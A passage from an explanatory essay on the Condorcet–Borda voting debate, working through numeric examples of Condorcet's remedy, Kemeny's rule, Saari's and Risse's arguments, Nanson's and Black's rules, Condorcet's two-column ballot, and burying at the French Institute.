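Condorcet stated the remedy in two ways. The version in the preliminary discourse starts from the largest majority. The version in the main text starts from the smallest. If the majorities contradict one another, one successively deletes the propositions with the smallest majorities and adopts the opinion the rest form. The two versions agree when there are three candidates, but with four it is hard to tell what either requires.

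Suppose a candidate D joins the second election, and 29 of the voters rank D first while the other 31 rank D last. D then loses to A, B and C by 31 to 29 each, and the majorities among A, B and C don't change. Deleting the smallest majorities first removes D's three defeats, although they conflict with no other majority, and then removes A's majority over B. The remaining majorities rank B above C and C above A but don't rank D, so B and D are both undefeated, even though D is the Condorcet loser.

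Starting from the top, one accepts B over C and then C over A. The next proposition, A over B, contradicts these two before D has a place in the ranking. The ranking is still incomplete, so the assembly cannot stop, but Condorcet did not explain how to continue. One sensible rule is to skip A over B and accept the rest, which gives BCAD.

Barnett finds no worked example, in the *Essai* or elsewhere, that would settle the matter. Condorcet's lists of majorities for four and five candidates don't settle it, because A beats every other candidate in both. Isaac Todhunter, a nineteenth-century mathematician and historian of probability, complained that the "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel" in his experience of mathematical works.

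### The most likely ranking

In *Condorcet's theory of voting*, the economist Peyton Young (1990) uses Condorcet's purpose to resolve the majority cycle. If the candidates have a true order from best to worst and voters sometimes misjudge it, a voting rule should pick the ranking that is most likely to be correct. Young reads Condorcet's remedy as a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the ranking that, if true, would make the actual votes most probable.

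Suppose that each voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with probability *p*, greater than one-half, and that all these judgements are independent. The 60 voters make 180 judgements about the three pairs. If *s* of them agree with a given ranking, the probability of the votes, supposing that ranking to be true, is

*p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(180 − *s*).

Each extra judgement that agrees multiplies this by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is greater than 1. The most likely ranking is therefore the one with the largest *s*, whatever the exact value of *p*. Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses this ranking.

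BCA scores 104 in the second election, the sum of 42 votes for B over C, 27 for B over A and 35 for C over A. The last column below assumes that *p* = 0.6 and that all six rankings were equally likely before the vote.

| Ranking | Judgements that agree | Probability of being the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | 104 | 82% |
| ABC | 100 | 16% |
| BAC | 94 | 1.4% |
| CAB | 86 | 0.06% |
| CBA | 80 | less than 0.01% |
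| ACB | 76 | less than 0.01% |

Based on the vote between A and B alone, the probability that A is better than B is about 92%. When the other votes are included, it falls to 16%, nearly all of which comes from the ranking ABC.

With three candidates, Kemeny's rule always agrees with Condorcet's remedy. Keeping all three majorities would give a score of 110, but they form a cycle, so a ranking must reverse at least one. Reversing A over B loses six votes and gives 104, while reversing C over A loses ten and reversing B over C loses 24. The rule is also Condorcet-consistent, because moving a Condorcet winner up one place from any lower position would change only one pair and raise the score.

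A voter who judges each pair independently could contradict himself, which a ranked ballot does not allow. At *p* = 0.6, 24% of voters would do so. Leaving out the contradictory answers does not affect the comparison, because it multiplies the probability of every possible ballot by the same factor, whichever ranking is true.

A more doubtful assumption is that *p* is the same for every pair. It means that a voter is as likely to rank the worst candidate above the best as to rank the second-best above the best. If voters make more mistakes when candidates are close in merit, a different model is needed, and it may give a different ranking.

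Young also defends the rule without assuming that a true ranking exists. It is the only rule for ranking candidates that satisfies several standard requirements and a variant of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the social ranking of two candidates depend only on how voters rank those two.

### Is Kemeny's rule what Condorcet meant?

Young's reading fits Condorcet's purpose and his three-candidate example better than it fits his wording, because Condorcet doesn't tell the assembly to add up votes across propositions in either version of the remedy. With four candidates, adding them up can change the winner.

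Inserting a new candidate D immediately below B on every ballot in the second election gives 23 ABDC, 17 BDCA, 2 BDAC, 10 CABD and 8 CBDA. All 60 voters prefer B to D. Both B and D beat C by 42 to 18, C beats A by 35 to 25, and A beats both B and D by 33 to 27. Accepting majorities from largest to smallest gives the complete ranking BDCA before reaching A's two victories. Deleting the smallest majorities first removes those victories and gives the same ranking, so B wins under both methods.

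Kemeny's rule elects A because the ranking ABDC scores 235 and BDCA scores 233. ABDC overrides only C's majority of ten votes over A, while BDCA overrides two majorities of six votes each, for a total of 12. Young has probably found the method that Condorcet's assumptions call for, but it isn't clear that Condorcet described the same procedure.

Urken also complains that voting theorists, with significant exceptions, have treated Condorcet as trying to maximise the voters' collective utility, when his concern was with correct decisions. This objection doesn't apply to the likelihood argument, which is about correct decisions. But in Urken's account, Condorcet wanted both to make the right choice likely and to make a vote without a winner unlikely, and he repeatedly treated the voters' competence as more important than any structural feature of a voting process. Competence doesn't affect which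 ranking Kemeny's rule selects. The ranking is the same at *p* = 0.51 as at *p* = 0.99, though it deserves much less confidence at 0.51.

### The best candidate and the best ranking

Voter competence matters again when an assembly needs only the single best candidate, not a full ranking. Young found that the Borda count can then be a better guide than the top of the most likely ranking. For example, in an election with 31 ABC, 9 BCA and 20 CBA ballots, A beats both B and C by 31 to 29, and B beats C by 40 to 20. A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count elects B with 69 points to A's 62.

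The highest Kemeny score is 102, for ABC. BAC has 100, BCA has 98, and no other ranking has more than 82. If *p* is 0.55 and the rankings were equally likely beforehand, ABC is the true ranking with probability 46%, BAC with 31% and BCA with 21%. ABC is the most likely ranking, but B comes first in both BAC and BCA, so B is the best candidate with probability 52%, compared with 47% for A.

| Value of *p* | A is best | B is best | C is best |
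|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 47% | 52% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 39% | less than 0.1% |

The advantage passes from B to A when *p* rises above about 0.56. As voters become more reliable, small differences in score matter more, and ABC's lead over the other rankings grows.

When *p* is very close to one-half, the candidate most likely to be best is always the Borda winner, as long as there is no tie. The probability of a ranking then rises almost in proportion to its score, so the candidates can be compared by the total score of the rankings that put them first. For B, those rankings are BAC and BCA. Both scores include B's votes against A and against C. One also includes the votes for A over C and the other the votes for C over A, which together add up to 60. Every candidate's total includes the same 60, so the candidates differ only in the sum of their own pairwise votes, which is the Borda count.

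This justifies Borda's method in Condorcet's own terms, but only for voters who are barely better than chance. To choose between A and B on these grounds, the assembly would have to know whether its members are right about 55% or 60% of the time, which it can hardly learn from the ballots of one close election.

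## Condorcet's 81 voters against the Borda count

Near the end of the preliminary discourse of the *Essai*, Condorcet objects to the Borda count with another invented election, this one with 81 voters. The objection doesn't depend on how reliable the voters are. In Barnett's translation, Condorcet first grants that the method is very simple and that well-chosen points would avoid many of the ordinary method's wrong results, but he denies that it avoids them all.

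| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | ABC |
| 1 | ACB |
| 29 | BAC |
| 10 | BCA |
| 10 | CAB |
| 1 | CBA |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12, which makes C the Condorcet loser. The Borda count, with 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, elects B.

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
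| A | 31 | 39 | 11 | 182 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 | 190 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 | 114 |

### Why no choice of points elects A

Someone who favors a points system but wants A to win might try other values for the three places. Condorcet anticipated this by describing the method of the "celebrated Geometer" without Borda's equal steps, as giving one point for a first place, less for a second and less again for a third. Barnett thinks Condorcet was targeting Borda's weak argument for equal steps.

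With 1 point for a first place, *s* for a second and none for a third, the totals are

A = 31 + 39*s*, B = 39 + 31*s*, C = 11 + 11*s*.

B leads A by 8(1 − *s*) points, so B is ahead whenever *s* is less than 1. They tie on 70 at *s* = 1, and A wins outright only if *s* is greater than 1. No scoring rule that values first place above second therefore elects A, the Condorcet winner. With Borda's 21 voters, by contrast, the Condorcet winner was elected whenever a second place was worth more than one-seventh of a first.

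The reason is easier to see if one counts, for each candidate, the ballots that rank that candidate first (*F*) and the ballots that rank that candidate first or second (*T*). The score is (1 − *s*)*F* + *sT*, a weighted average of the two counts. A and B are both in the top two on 70 ballots, but B has 39 first places to A's 31, so B is ahead whenever *F* has any weight. Neither count shows A's one-vote majority over B, because that majority depends on how A and B are ranked relative to each other on each ballot.

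Condorcet used 81 voters, but seven are enough: three rank the candidates ABC, two BCA, one BAC and one CAB. A beats both B and C by 4 to 3. A and B have three first places each, but B has three second places and A only two. A therefore ties with B under plurality and loses to B under every scoring rule that gives points for second place. *How many voters are needed for paradoxes?* (Weber 2002) gives a general procedure for finding such small profiles, and an upper bound on the number of voters needed to keep a Condorcet winner from coming strictly first under any scoring rule.

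### Peter, Paul and Jack

Condorcet returned to the example in his 1788 book on provincial assemblies, part of which is available in English as *On the Constitution and the Functions of Provincial Assemblies* (1994). He renamed the candidates from A, B and C to Peter, Paul and Jack, and objected that Borda's count lets votes about Jack decide between Peter and Paul.

Borda's own second method, adding up pairwise votes, makes Condorcet's objection precise. Peter gets 41 votes against Paul and 60 against Jack, for a total of 101. Paul gets 40 against Peter and 69 against Jack, for a total of 109. Paul loses to Peter by one vote but wins the count because he gets nine more votes against Jack than Peter does.

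Those nine votes come from the eleven voters who place Jack between the other two. Ten of them rank Paul first and Peter last, and one does the opposite. Whichever of Peter and Paul is higher on a ballot gains one point on the other if they are adjacent and two if Jack is between them.

If Jack withdraws, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40, though no voter has changed his mind about either of them. Jack loses heavily to both rivals and comes last under every scoring rule. Borda had attacked plurality with an election in which the withdrawal of B or C would have changed the winner, and Condorcet used much the same argument against the rule Borda proposed in its place.

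Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, identifies Condorcet's demand with the modern independence of irrelevant alternatives. With only two candidates, a 55% majority for one is a 45% minority for the other, and nothing else affects the result. Condorcet, as Blin paraphrases him, wanted a rule for many candidates to keep this feature. Blin also believes that Condorcet's main motive was to stop voters from misrepresenting their preferences. That may have been one of his concerns, but the 81-voter example doesn't depend on misrepresentation, since Paul wins even if every voter is sincere.

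A majority of 41 to 40 is a weak reason to call the election of Paul (B) a mistake. On Young's reconstruction of Condorcet's theory, where each voter judges each pair correctly with probability *p*, 170 of the 243 pairwise judgements agree with the ranking ABC and 169 with BAC. ABC is therefore only *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to be the true ranking, a difference equivalent to one voter's judgement of one pair. If *p* is 0.6, A is the best candidate with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. If *p* is below about 0.515, B is more likely than A to be the best candidate. Condorcet had a valid counterexample to the claim that points always elect the majority's choice, but on his own theory of evidence the error in this election would be small.

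### When a majority's first choice loses

Barnett's 26-voter example already showed that the Borda count can reject a majority's first choice. A simpler profile, which she also sets for students, has 51 ABC ballots and 49 BCA ballots. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, A has 202, B has 249 and C has 149, so B wins even though 51 of the 100 voters rank A first. Barnett notes that Condorcet gave no example of this kind.

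C's effect on the result is odder than Jack's was, because all 100 voters prefer B to C. There is therefore no case for electing C, yet without C on the ballot B would lose to A by 51 to 49. If the 49 had all voted BAC instead, A would have won by 251 points to 249. If at least three of them had kept to BCA, B would still have won.

B can also win when the majority for A is larger than 51 to 49. With 66 ABC ballots and 34 BCA ballots, B wins by 234 points to 232. So one cannot defend the Borda count by saying that it overrules only majorities of a vote or two. But this profile is a weaker objection to scoring rules in general. Plurality elects A in both versions, and any rule that makes a second place worth less than 2/51 of a first also elects A with 51 and 49 voters.

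B's supporters can reply that nobody ranks B last, while 49 voters rank A last. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (Risse, 2005) quotes at length a more general version of this argument by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett treated the number of candidates a voter places between two others as a rough measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. On this view, the 49 BCA voters care more about the choice between A and B than the 51 ABC voters do. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40, but B wins by 50 to 42 if a preference counts twice when C comes in between. Dummett concluded that the Borda count's result inherently tends to change when new candidates are added, and that anyone who calls this a fatal defect is in effect already arguing for majority decision.

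Maskin defends the Borda count along similar lines in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He argues that independence of irrelevant alternatives is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to the intensity of preferences, and he proposes a weaker condition that allows this.

The measure is rough. A voter can rank B and A next to each other and still strongly prefer one to the other, or put C between them and hardly care which of the three wins. The measure also depends on which candidates stand. Suppose a fourth candidate much like C enters and all 81 voters rank the newcomer right after C. B's lead over A grows from 8 points to 17, though presumably nobody feels any more strongly about A and B than before. Dummett expected the measure to become less crude as the number of options grows, which is plausible if the options are spread over the whole range of merit,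 but much less so if several are nearly identical.

### Saari's cancellation argument

The mathematician Donald Saari replies without mentioning strength of feeling. He asks which groups of voters balance one another so exactly that removing them should not affect the result. In a passage that Risse quotes, Saari starts with two candidates, Sally with 45 supporters and Bill with 40. If each of Bill's supporters is paired with one of Sally's, each pair is a tie, and Sally wins because she has five supporters left over.

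With three candidates, Saari cancels two kinds of ballot groups. One is a pair of opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA. The other is a balanced cycle, with equal numbers of ABC, BCA and CAB ballots, or of their reverses, CBA, ACB and BAC. In a balanced cycle each candidate comes first, second and third equally often, so Saari concludes that no candidate has an advantage.

Condorcet's profile contains ten balanced cycles of ABC, BCA and CAB ballots and one of CBA, ACB and BAC. Removing the first ten cycles leaves 20 ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC and 1 CBA. Removing the other cycle leaves 20 ABC and 28 BAC. All 48 remaining voters put C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. B's lead of eight equals its margin under the Borda count, because a balanced cycle gives every candidate the same number of points.

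| Ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cycles of ABC, BCA and CAB | 20 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 10 |
| One cycle of CBA, ACB and BAC | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| The other 48 ballots | 20 to 28 | 48 to 0 | 48 to 0 |
| All 81 ballots | 41 to 40 | 60 to 21 | 69 to 12 |

A's majority over B comes entirely from the cycles. The ten larger ones put A ten votes ahead of B and ten votes behind C. Under the pairwise rule, the gain over B decides the election, while the loss to C doesn't change the result because the 48 other voters all prefer A to C and A still wins that comparison easily. This is probably the most persuasive part of Saari's analysis. Condorcet complained that votes about C help B, and Saari can answer that the pairwise rule counts A's gain from a cycle but disregards its loss.

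If balanced cycles and pairs of opposite ballots must both cancel, the Borda count is the only rule left. Part of the reason is easy to check. A balanced cycle is a tie under every scoring rule, since each candidate is in each place equally often. One ABC ballot and one CBA ballot give A and C one point each and B 2*s* points, which is a tie only if *s* is one-half, as in the Borda count. Pairwise majorities tie on these two ballots, but on a balanced cycle each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, both by 2 to 1.

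Saari also gives a much broader argument for the Borda count in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Voting paradoxes*. Suppose the same voters decide among every subset of the candidates, with a scoring rule for each subset. For almost all choices of rules, any list of results can occur, such as ABCD with all four candidates and DCB without A. The Borda count allows the fewest such lists, and every list it allows can also occur under any other choice of scoring rules. With six candidates, plurality allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many. Other scoring rules can therefore also produce the reversal that Condorcet found when C withdraws, along with many that the Borda count rules out. However, the comparison covers only scoring rules, all of which a follower of Condorcet rejects.

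### Risse's objection

Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, defends Kemeny's rule, which he calls "the Condorcet Proposal", as the proper general form of majority decision. He accepts Saari's cancellation of opposite rankings, which removes one vote from each side of every pair. But removing the cycle CBA, ACB and BAC takes away two votes for "B is better than A" and one for "A is better than B", with the same imbalance in the other two pairs. Risse argues that this is not neutral for someone who thinks an election should measure support for opinions about pairs, and that such a person need not treat the cycle as a tie that can be removed.

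Kemeny's rule produces a tie when the whole electorate is a balanced cycle. With one ABC, one BCA and one CAB ballot, each of those three rankings agrees with five pairwise judgements and each of the other three with four, so A, B and C each top one of the winning rankings. But in Condorcet's election the ten cycles add 50 to the score of ABC and only 40 to that of BAC, turning a nine-point deficit for ABC into a one-point lead.

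Saari therefore needs a balanced cycle to count as a tie both on its own and when other voters join it. The second premise is a case of reinforcement, the requirement that if two electorates share some winners, exactly those shared winners win when the electorates merge. Many people who would accept the first premise have probably never thought about the second. *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, a critical page on a voting-reform site, quotes a 2000 SIAM News article in which Dana Mackenzie reports that everyone Saari had asked thought a profile with cyclic symmetry should be a tie. Kemeny's rule also gives a tie for such a profile.

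Risse proposes a cancellation principle that both camps can accept. It allows the removal of any set of ballots in which, for every pair of candidates, equal numbers of voters prefer each to the other. Removing such a set doesn't change the result under either the Borda count or Kemeny's rule. To justify cancelling balanced cycles too, Saari has to add that the purpose of an election is to compare the candidates' standing across all the ballots, which is already the idea behind the Borda count. Risse concludes that one can't determine from the ballots alone which of them cancel, and that there is no neutral way of looking at them.

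Risse thinks it is a mistake to reject a rule because one of its results looks wrong, without asking whether the result still looks wrong to someone who accepts the reasons for the rule. He thinks it is also a mistake to reject a rule for violating a requirement that appeals only to its opponents. By this standard, Condorcet's 81 voters don't refute the Borda count, and Saari's subtraction doesn't refute Condorcet's method. Risse considers both methods reasonable, and holds that some candidates will lose who would have won under an equally defensible rule. He also requires positive arguments for a rule, and those for plurality are weak, so a supporter of plurality can't defend it just by saying that A's victory in Borda's example doesn't trouble him.

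### A school election that both sides could use

Saari illustrates one of his objections to pairwise voting with a school that has 800 voters and a growing number of pupils. The voters decide separately whether to raise teachers' pay and whether to hire more teachers. Of the 800, 300 want only the raise, 350 want only the hiring, and 150 want neither. The raise loses by 500 to 300 and the hiring by 450 to 350, so the 150 get their way even though the other 650 each wanted one of the two measures.

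Risse replies that the voters should have ranked the three complete policies. He supplies rankings to show the result, using R for the raise, H for hiring and N for neither.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | RNH |
| 200 | RHN |
| 140 | HRN |
| 210 | HNR |
| 110 | NRH |
| 40 | NHR |

R beats H by 410 to 390 and N by 440 to 360, and H beats N by 550 to 250. Kemeny's rule elects R. Risse says this result has a good claim to be the will of the people and hopes Saari would agree.

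Saari has good reason not to accept R as the winner. The Borda count elects H, with 940 pairwise votes to R's 850 and N's 610. H also has more first places than R, 350 to 300, and is in the top two on more ballots, 590 to 550, so no scoring rule elects R. Risse has accidentally built another election of the same kind as Condorcet's. His reply still answers the original objection, because that problem came from splitting one decision into two questions, and both rules avoid N once voters rank whole policies. But supporters of the Borda count would not share his view that R is a sensible result, because they think it is a mistake to let a majority of 20 votes outweigh everything else on 800 ballots.

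### The voters who go round in circles

Saari had another argument for cancelling cycles, which does not rest on fairness between candidates. Suppose we know only that three voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by 2 to 1 each. They may have voted ABC, BCA and CAB. But the counts would be the same if two of them cast opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, and the third had circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A. There are three such combinations, one for each pair of opposite rankings. In the one remaining possibility, two voters have these circular preferences and the third has the reverse. Four of the five possibilities include a voter with circular preferences, and for these Saari considers a circular result appropriate. He infers that pairwise voting treats a balanced cycle as if it came from irrational voters, even though there are none.

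Risse accepts this objection to the simple rule of joining pairwise majorities into a ranking, but not to Kemeny's rule. If voters submit rankings, their preferences are known not to be circular. If some voters cannot rank the candidates, Risse argues, the Borda count is undefined, so Saari cannot claim it does any better.

Saari answered a year later, in a note to Saari (2006), *Which is better*. He points out that Borda totals can be computed from pairwise votes, even when a voter's preferences are circular. A voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gives each candidate one vote, so they tie. Saari adds that he and Katri Sieberg had used this method in engineering decisions, where circular data do occur.

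Saari is right on this point, since Borda's second method doesn't require anyone to have a ranking. But this removes only one of Risse's replies. When every ballot is a ranking, it is not by itself an objection to using the pairwise counts that other, stranger ballots could have produced them. Borda totals also lose information. The ballots ABC and CBA give the same totals as BAC and CAB, and nobody would say that using the totals therefore means mistaking one pair of voters for the other. Treating the five possibilities as equally likely is also hard to justify, since consistent rankings are presumably far more common than circular preferences.

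Saari had also objected that under Kemeny's rule a single extra voter among 17,000 can move a candidate from the bottom to the top. This can happen when C beats B and B beats A by equal margins, and A beats C by a larger one. The rule must reverse one of the two smaller majorities. Reversing B's win over A gives ACB, with B last, and reversing C's win over B gives BAC, with B first, so one more ballot can decide between them. Risse replied that in majority voting a tiny change can always change the outcome. In 2006 Saari remarked that the change could just as well be one in 17,000,001. Kemeny's rule does allow this jump, and the Borda count allows a similar one only when all three totals are almost equal. But the jump under Kemeny's rule requires a majority cycle, and Condorcet's 81 voters don't produce one, so changing one vote there would at most swap A and B.

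The other dispute was over the word "reasonable". Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver had shown that under approval voting, in which each voter may vote for any number of candidates, sincere ballots can reproduce the results of virtually every proposed rule. Risse took this as support for his view that several rules are reasonable. Saari answered that he had proved the same fact in 1988 as a criticism of approval voting, because it means sincere voters can elect a candidate they do not want. He doubted that Risse's "reasonable" meant very much if all these results were acceptable. Saari's objection to this evidence is fair, but Risse's argument about balanced cycles doesn't rely on Brams and Sanver's finding.

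The remaining disagreement is about whether an election should judge candidates against the whole field or in pairs. Saari assumes that a candidate's standing in the whole field matters, so a gain against one rival and an equal loss to another cancel out. Condorcet and Risse assume that each pair should be decided separately, and that A's weakness against C is no reason to put A below B. Under each assumption, the other side's favourite example is not a problem. Condorcet's assumption seems safer where candidates can enter or withdraw for reasons unrelated to merit, since Jack's presence can then decide the election by accident. Saari's is more attractive when the field is fixed and every voter has considered every candidate.

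Neither side has persuaded the other. Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, took the exchange as a sign that the old controversy was still very active. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) describes a recent shift towards the Borda count, with Saari's work as a main reason.

### Nanson's rule and Black's rule

Two later rules combine Borda's points with Condorcet's requirement. One is Nanson's, which repeatedly eliminates candidates at or below the average Borda score. For the 81 voters, the average is 162 points, so the rule eliminates C, with 114, and keeps A, with 182, and B, with 190. A then wins the recount against B by 41 to 40. For the 51 ABC and 49 BCA ballots, the average is 200, and A narrowly stays in with 202. The rule again eliminates C, and A beats B by 51 to 49.

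The city of Marquette, Michigan, used Nanson's rule in the 1920s, and the University of Melbourne used it until 1983. In 2022 Edward Foley and Eric Maskin proposed that American elections use a closely related rule, which removes only the candidate with the lowest score in each round.

Duncan Black's 1958 rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, according to Accurate Democracy, a website on voting methods. Black's rule also elects A in both of these elections.

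The two rules can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. Take eleven voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | ABC |
| 4 | BCA |
| 2 | CAB |

A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5. Adding up each candidate's pairwise votes gives B 13, A 12 and C 8, for an average of 11. Black's rule elects B, who has the highest total. Nanson's rule removes C, who is below the average, and then elects A, who beats B.

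Condorcet's own remedy also elects A, since C's win over A is the smallest majority and the first to be dropped. Nanson's rule and Condorcet's remedy always agree when three candidates form a majority cycle with no ties. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by the smallest margin. A's lead over B is bigger than its deficit against C, so A's Borda score is above average. C's lead over A is smaller than its deficit against B, so C's score is below average and C is eliminated. A is then either the only candidate left or faces B and wins. For three candidates, Nanson's rule is therefore less of a compromise than it looks. It uses Borda's arithmetic to reach Condorcet's result, and Saari could make the same complaint about it as about the pairwise rule.

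Black's rule gives Borda's count a larger role, but uses it in exactly the elections where the majorities are hardest to interpret, and Condorcet's objection about the third candidate applies again. B is three votes behind A when the two are compared, and wins only because B does four votes better than A against C.

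## The rules in use in Geneva and at the French Institute, 1793 to 1803

Neither Borda's count nor Condorcet's pairwise rule was used in the popular elections of the French Revolution. According to Barnett, some local assemblies chose their delegates to the National Convention, the parliament of the new republic, with a runoff between the top two candidates. Others voted by voice, so they had no ballots to count. Condorcet chaired the committee that drafted a constitution for the republic, and he presented the draft to the Convention in February 1793. It has a complicated electoral system but doesn't mention pairwise comparison, probably because local assemblies all over France would have had to count the votes for every pair of candidates.

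### Condorcet's two columns

The draft constitution uses a ballot with two columns. To fill one post, each voter writes the name of the best candidate in the first column and the next best in a supplementary column. If more than half of the voters name the same candidate in the first column, that candidate wins. Otherwise, the officials add up each candidate's votes from both columns, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

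The method does well on the examples that Borda and Condorcet had used against plurality:

| Election | First column (A, B, C) | Both columns (A, B, C) | Winner | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's 21 voters | 8, 7, 6 | 8, 14, 20 | C | C |
| Condorcet's first 60 voters | 23, 19, 18 | 25, 35, 60 | C | C |
| Condorcet's second 60 voters | 23, 19, 18 | 35, 50, 35 | B | none |
| Condorcet's 81 voters | 31, 39, 11 | 70, 70, 22 | A and B tie | A |

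In the third election, which has a majority cycle, Condorcet's own remedy also elects B. The tie in the last row is more awkward for him, because he had invented that example of 81 voters to show that Borda's points can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. When no candidate has a majority in the first column, the new method is a scoring rule that counts second place as much as first, so his objection to points applies to it too.

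Geneva, then an independent republic, adopted the method. McLean writes that it was meant to elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and that it did not work. In 1794 the Genevan mathematician Simon Lhuilier analysed its failings, including that a Condorcet winner can lose. This happens in the seven-voter version of Condorcet's objection to Borda (three ABC, two BCA, one BAC and one CAB). A is the Condorcet winner, but no candidate has four first places, so first and second places are added together and B wins with 6 votes to A's 5.

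The method can also elect a Condorcet loser, as these twelve voters show:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | BAC |
| 5 | CAB |
| 1 | BCA |
| 1 | CBA |

B and C have six first places each, which is half the votes, so neither has a majority. A has no first places and loses to both B and C by 7 to 5. Ten voters have written A in the second column, so A wins with 10 votes against 7 each for B and C. Borda's count would have put A last. Condorcet had begun the *Essai*'s discussion of elections by attacking a rule because it can choose the candidate furthest from what the majority wants, and his simplified method has the same fault.

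A voter who fills in the second column honestly may also help defeat their own first choice. Among the 81 voters, A and B tie at 70. If one ABC voter writes C in the second column instead of B, A wins by 70 to 69.

### Borda's count at the Institute

The Convention rejected the draft constitution in June 1793. Condorcet attacked the version that replaced it, spent eight months in hiding to avoid arrest, and died in custody in March 1794. Borda survived the Terror and went back to work on the metric system.

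In 1795 a National Institute replaced the royal academies, and its members elected newcomers by Borda's count. Barnett credits the choice of method to Pierre Daunou, a historian and politician who, according to McLean, had been an associate of Condorcet. Sources disagree about when the Institute adopted the count. Barnett gives 1795 and McLean 1796, perhaps because one date is for the recommendation and the other for its first use. Royal Holloway's *Jean-Charles de Borda*, a short notice based on a 1919 biography by Jean Mascart and Emile Picard, dates the adoption to around year VI of the revolutionary calendar, or 1797–98. By any of these dates, more than ten years had passed since Borda published his method. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin therefore overstate the speed of its adoption when they write that the Academy was so impressed by his analysis that it quickly adopted the method.

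In Spain, the mathematician José Isidoro Morales read about this in a newspaper. He worked out his own justification of the count and sent it to the Institute in 1797. He thought the method suitable for choosing people but not for voting on propositions, a distinction that Laplace also drew. As far as McLean knows, nobody at the Institute read Morales's work, and it lay there for almost two centuries.

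### Burying

Members of the Institute soon found a way to exploit the count. Daunou wrote in a later report that electors had been seen putting their favourite first, which he considered fair, and also deliberately moving the favourite's most dangerous competitors to the end of the list. Ranking a strong rival lower than one really thinks, to hurt that rival's chances, is now called burying. The University of Fribourg's *La pensée politique francophone* reproduces the passage from Daunou's report in French.

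Voters can change the result of Borda's count by ranking candidates insincerely. In Condorcet's example of 81 voters, the count elects B over the Condorcet winner, A. Thirty of the voters honestly rank the candidates ABC. If nine of them write ACB instead, B loses one point on each of those ballots and drops from 190 to 181. A is still first on them, so A's total stays at 182 and A wins. With eight such voters, A and B would tie.

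B's supporters can do the same. Another 29 voters honestly rank the candidates BAC, and if two of them write BCA, A drops to 180 and B wins again. Each side then has a reason to recruit more buriers, and the result if everyone joins in is in the last row:

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 182 | 190 | 114 | B |
| Nine ABC voters write ACB | 182 | 181 | 123 | A |
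| The same, and two BAC voters write BCA | 180 | 181 | 125 | B |
| All 30 ABC voters write ACB, and all 29 BAC voters write BCA | 153 | 160 | 173 | C |

C wins although 59 of the 81 voters actually think C is the worst of the three. Borda's count never elects a candidate who is a Condorcet loser according to the rankings on the ballots. But if voters misreport their rankings, it can elect a candidate whom a majority would reject in favour of either rival.

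Longer lists make burying more powerful. With three candidates, an elector who moves a rival from second place to last takes one point away from him. With ten, the same move takes away eight points, and the elector can fill the places in between with obscure names.

McLean treats burying as a practical consequence of letting votes about a third candidate affect the choice between two others. This is right about Borda's count, but burying can also affect the result under pairwise rules. On the ballots in the last row of the table, C beats A by 50 to 31 and B by 42 to 39, so any Condorcet-consistent rule elects C as well. Burying can also succeed when only some of one candidate's supporters do it. Suppose the assembly uses Condorcet's rule and 21 of the 29 BAC voters write BCA, while everyone else votes honestly. A still beats B by 41 to 40 and B still beats C by 69 to 12, but C now beats A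 by 42 to 39. This creates a majority cycle, which Condorcet's rule resolves by dropping the smallest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Burying can therefore change the result of this election under either rule, although it takes 21 voters under Condorcet's and only nine under Borda's.

### "Only for honest men"

Borda's answer to the problem, "My scheme is intended only for honest men," is probably the best-known sentence attributed to him. It isn't in the 1784 memoir. Barnett takes it from Mascart's biography, which appeared 120 years after Borda's death, and writes that Borda "is famously reported" to have said it. McLean quotes a slightly different English version and says that Daunou's account of the Institute confirms it, but he may mean only that the members behaved as the remark implies. The Fribourg slides give the words in French without a source.

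If Borda said it, he cannot have been answering Daunou's report, because he died in February 1799 and Daunou presented the report in 1801. He could have been replying to a colleague who raised the problem earlier, perhaps after seeing it at the Institute.

Whatever its origin, the remark limits the count to electors who report their rankings truthfully even when a false one would serve them better. Borda had spent his career in an Academy where elections were part of a factional quarrel. An honest elector is also at a disadvantage if others bury a strong rival, ranking that candidate lower than they really would. Officials can't correct for this, because the ballot ACB looks the same whether the elector really prefers C to B or is trying to stop B.

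### Laplace's defence and his doubt

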